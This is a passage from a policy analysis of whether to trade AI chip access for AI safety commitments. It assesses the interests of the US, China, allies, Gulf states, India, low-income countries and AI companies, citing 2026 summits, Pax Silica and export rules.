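| Gulf states | Chip deals with Washington | Rulers, with state investment funds able to pay |
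| Singapore and Malaysia | Individual American licences, or Chinese chips for smaller systems | The cabinet, and parliament for new laws |
| India | Its large market and its separate ties with Washington | The cabinet, and parliament for new laws |
| Low-income countries | Open models, and Chinese training and infrastructure | Foreign donors, including the US Congress |

### The United States

The US government wants other countries to use American AI, and it wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, AsiaOne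 reports.

Some safety rules would still serve American aims. Reports of Chinese accidents would be useful to the US government, and better security abroad would protect American model weights from theft. Wider access also helps the United States, since chip sales earn money and win partners. The United States would gain less from combining the two, because it would have to refuse chips to a friendly state with poor safety rules and could no longer use the same leverage to get investment or help against Iran.

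The main American programme for AI partners currently asks them largely to avoid strict rules. The State Department launched Pax Silica, an AI supply chain initiative, with seven countries in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 members, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on expanding access to AI, according to ITIF's *pax silica timeline* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

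The statement does not rule out a later safety agreement, because a country can favour growth and still require tests of frontier models. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* calls trustworthy systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". But a government that has pleased Washington by promising light regulation has little reason to offer strict regulation for the same reward.

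The US government would find it harder to offer money than chips. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). A fund for AI in African clinics would also need Congress's approval, and it would do less for American industry.

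The president can loosen export rules without Congress, but his officials do not always agree on them. Bessent had spoken publicly of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but played them down after Shenzhen. Signatures from Kenya or Singapore are unlikely to settle such arguments, but a Chinese commitment that American inspectors could check might, because both Treasury and Commerce are mainly worried about Chinese AI.

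### China

China wants chips, but unlike Singapore it also develops frontier AI. If the US government sold China advanced chips in return for a promise to limit training, the sale would increase China's ability to do what the promise forbade. American controls now aim to slow Chinese developers by keeping chips scarce. Under the deal, the US government would instead depend on China keeping its promise, and could not recover the chips if China broke it.

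The exchange is also flawed from China's side, because a strict limit on training would remove one of the main reasons to buy the chips. Chinese companies also need more computing power to run existing models, and they could still use the chips for that. That suggests a narrower trade, in which China would receive chips only for monitored data centres that do not train frontier models. China would have to admit inspectors, and the United States would have to trust that the inspectors could tell whether the chips were being used to train models or to run them.

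The US government could instead promise not to tighten its controls as long as China kept its safety commitments. China would get no more chips than it could already buy, but its government would have something to lose. The promise's value would depend on whether Chinese officials believed an American president would keep it.

Safety rules alone would give China warnings of American accidents and some protection against misuse. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to the Chinese account cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026). Compute access alone would give China better chips, though Chinese buyers have ordered few of the H200s they can already get. In return for accepting strict limits, China would probably be most interested in American restraint, because a Chinese company that paused a training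 run, even if it had received many chips, would fall behind if OpenAI carried on.

#### Talks since September

At their Washington summit in September, the US and China announced the channel for AI incidents together with plans to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House also said that China would buy American coal and that talks on rare earths would continue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House's planned "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China was to meet by November. None of these announcements made the incident channel depend on chips or tariffs.

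Besides the agreement on military decisions, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. Nobody has defined the guardrails, so they commit neither government to much. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expected tariffs to be the main unfinished business.

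Rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, make a deal that trades chips for AI safety commitments less likely. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, and the US government still wants shipments restored to what it considers appropriate levels. If the US ever loosens its chip controls, China could offer rare earths in return, which would be easier for it than limiting its AI companies. The US would then have used its best offer to get rare earths instead of safety commitments.

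#### China as a supplier

China also competes to provide access. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. At the city's annual AI conference a year later, it was courting developing countries with training and infrastructure, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026).

The terms of that help could decide whether a combined deal works, because a state that the United States cut off could turn to the new organisation in Shanghai unless that organisation asked for the same safety rules. China therefore matters to the deal both for its own restraint and for its willingness to refuse help to states that reject those rules.

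The US government would have trouble winning that help through Pax Silica. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official Science and Technology Daily, accused the declaration's signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Chinese officials would see a safety agreement from this group as another attempt at exclusion, even if its rules were sensible.

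### Allies that make chips or already regulate AI

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands can already buy American chips with few restrictions, so access is a weak reward for them. A combined deal would still need them as suppliers, because their governments would have to block sales to states that broke the rules. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines used to manufacture chips.

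The allies' companies would worry most about China, which is among ASML's largest markets. If China stayed outside the agreement, they would lose sales there whenever the members tightened the penalties. If China joined and kept its commitments, they might regain business they have lost to export controls. The allies therefore have more to gain from Chinese membership than from any access the United States could offer them directly.

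These governments already sign documents on technology security when the United States asks. Japan and South Korea joined the San Francisco Declaration at once. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within about a week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026). The declaration's five working groups cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. None covers testing frontier models, but the security group could draft the data-centre checks that an access agreement would need.

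The European Union would probably accept testing and reporting rules without any reward. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models. An international agreement with similar duties would add little to European companies' burden and would also apply to their foreign rivals.

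Compute access matters more to some EU members than to others. The abandoned AI Diffusion rule put ten of them among America's favoured allies and limited access for the other 17, including Poland. A treaty that ruled out such a division would have some value for the Polish government, but the EU as a whole does not need to trade safety rules for that guarantee.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a strict halt would stop work in Britain as well as California. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release, and it depends on American companies for early access to them. The British government might bargain for early access, though it wants this for safety work.

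### States with large data centres

A combined deal is most likely to change the behaviour of states that host large data centres for other countries' companies. These states want many chips, and their safety rules would matter because someone could train a frontier model there.

The Emirates fit this description but already won licence-free access in July. They would accept inspections of their data centres in return for access only if the US government threatened to withdraw it. The threat might work, but Emirati officials would see it as a new demand after a finished deal. Researchers backed by the Abu Dhabi government also train their own models, called Falcon, so limits on training would restrict the country's own plans as well as its customers.

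Under safety rules alone, the Emirates would share in the general reduction in risk but face unwelcome questions from inspectors. They might still accept a combined deal that gave them something new, such as a say in how members set the limits on training. They could also help pay for it, since Emirati investment funds are rich enough to finance computing power in poorer countries and don't have to wait for parliamentary approval.

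Saudi Arabia has fewer alternatives. The American approval for its company Humain is capped, and Combs does not list the kingdom among the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. It might accept customer checks and limits on training in exchange for a larger and more predictable supply of compute.

Singapore was one of the seven countries that launched Pax Silica, but its companies were still subject to the November licence requirement. Its government would therefore have good reason to want a written guarantee with notice periods and a right of appeal.

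Singapore already supports practical steps such as incident reporting, so it doesn't need to be offered chips for them. An offer of chips could change its position on more expensive duties, such as turning away a profitable customer who refuses to explain a large training run. Negotiators who traded chips for incident reporting would waste them and have less to offer when they asked for inspections.

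Malaysia would have a similar choice, but it was not among the members of Pax Silica that The National listed in June. Neither were Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, the other countries that the November licence requirement names. A safety agreement open to all of them would give their companies a way to regain easier imports without their governments joining an American alliance against China. This could appeal to governments that trade heavily with both the United States and China, provided China did not punish them for joining the agreement.

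### India

India wants to be treated as both a maker of AI rules and a source of AI products. Its government subsidises computing power for local developers, some of whom train their own language models. In February 2026 it hosted a summit that produced the New Delhi Declaration, which the United States, the European Union, Britain, China, Iran and Russia signed. MeriTalk reports that the declaration's seven pillars include "democratizing AI resources" and "secure and trusted AI".

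The New Delhi Declaration covered both access and safety, and governments that agree on little else supported it. But it is not binding, and no government had to provide chips to get a safety rule or accept a safety rule to get chips. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how a real exchange would go.

India also joined Pax Silica on the sidelines of its own summit, according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. It can therefore pursue American technology through Pax Silica and a larger role for developing countries through another channel. A safety agreement would give India some protection from accidents elsewhere, while wider access would help its developers directly. A combined deal would help only if its conditions let India build its own frontier models.

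In 2008, India won an exemption from nuclear trade rules in return for putting its civilian reactors, but not its weapons programme, under international inspection. That gives its negotiators a reason to hold out for a similar arrangement on AI, which could allow inspectors into data centres that hold imported chips but not into government laboratories.

Such a compromise would stop companies from using India as a refuge, but it would not restrain an Indian government project. It might be acceptable while India remains well behind the United States and China. If India caught up, the laboratories that mattered would be uninspected, and the other members would already have given up their best means of persuading India to open them.

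### Low-income countries

Permission to buy chips is worth little to a government that cannot afford them. High public debt leaves many developing countries with limited room for expensive AI programmes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026). The paper argues that helping businesses adopt existing AI is a better opportunity. For these governments, useful access would mean electricity, internet connections, training or subsidised use of models, and someone else would have to pay for it.

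Their leaders also worry that rules will arrive before the benefits. Chen reports that the former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning." Enkhbayar no longer speaks for a government, and China was promoting its own offer at the conference. His complaint also applies poorly to frontier rules, which would affect almost no Mongolian companies because they don't train models large enough to be covered.

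Most low-income countries would give up little by accepting safety rules alone, and the rules would protect them a little from other people's mistakes, though compute access alone would help them more. They would probably sign a combined deal if donors paid in advance, but their participation would do little to stop dangerous training. The better reasons for donors to pay are to support development and to make rules that affect everyone more legitimate.

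Governments at the United Nations have readily endorsed both AI safety and benefit sharing when neither depended on the other. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-led one on building AI capacity in developing countries. Both passed without a vote, and the United States and China each supported the other's text. Neither government had to change its export rules as a result.

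A third resolution, in August 2025, created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the meeting as one of several summits during which the US and China moved further apart. Still, 170 countries took part, according to Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI. She and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the discussions on safety.

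Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want independent tests before developers release new systems, and public reports of incidents afterwards. They also propose a trust fund, modelled on one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to help poorer governments and researchers attend the talks. It would cost far less than providing chips and answer the complaint that rich countries write the rules alone. But the fund would pay only for attendance, and a government could attend every meeting without adopting any of the rules.

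Costa Rica belongs to Pax Silica. Its minister can support common safety rules in Geneva while her government works with the United States on supply chains, because neither depends on the other. A combined deal would force governments like hers to decide which of the two they value more.

### AI and chip companies

Company lobbying could decide whether the US government offers a combined deal. Frontier developers would gain most from rules that also restrained their rivals. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) reports that several of their chief executives, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, called for slower AI development in September 2026, citing loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

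Governments responded differently to the call. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora treated it as further evidence that the world needs common rules. Trump did not endorse such rules in Shenzhen, and he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The governments that signed the Paris Declaration agreed on steps that could make a later slowdown easier but don't require one.

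To slow down, the chief executives need to know that their competitors will too, including Chinese ones, but none of them needs Kenya to get compute. Developers may even oppose the compute part of a combined deal, because while chips are scarce, an American developer cannot buy a chip that goes to Malaysia. Offering Malaysia the use of finished models would suit developers much better, since it would bring them customers and leave the chips in their own data centres.

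The shortage also gives Nvidia less reason to campaign for the deal than exporters had to campaign for farm reform in the Uruguay Round. Nvidia can already sell nearly everything it makes, so opening Malaysia would mostly change who gets the chips. It still has a long-term interest in keeping foreign buyers away from Huawei, but that is a weaker motive than losing sales now would be. Policymakers in Washington are probably also less receptive to its argument for looser controls after the scandal over its ties to China.

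American cloud companies have a reason to resist a combined deal. The November licence requirement exempts them, so they can expand their data centres in Johor more easily than Malaysian competitors can, and they would lose this advantage if the deal gave Malaysian companies the same access. The Malaysian companies have the most to gain, but they can press only their own government, which would have to bargain for them with officials in Washington who hear mainly from the American companies.
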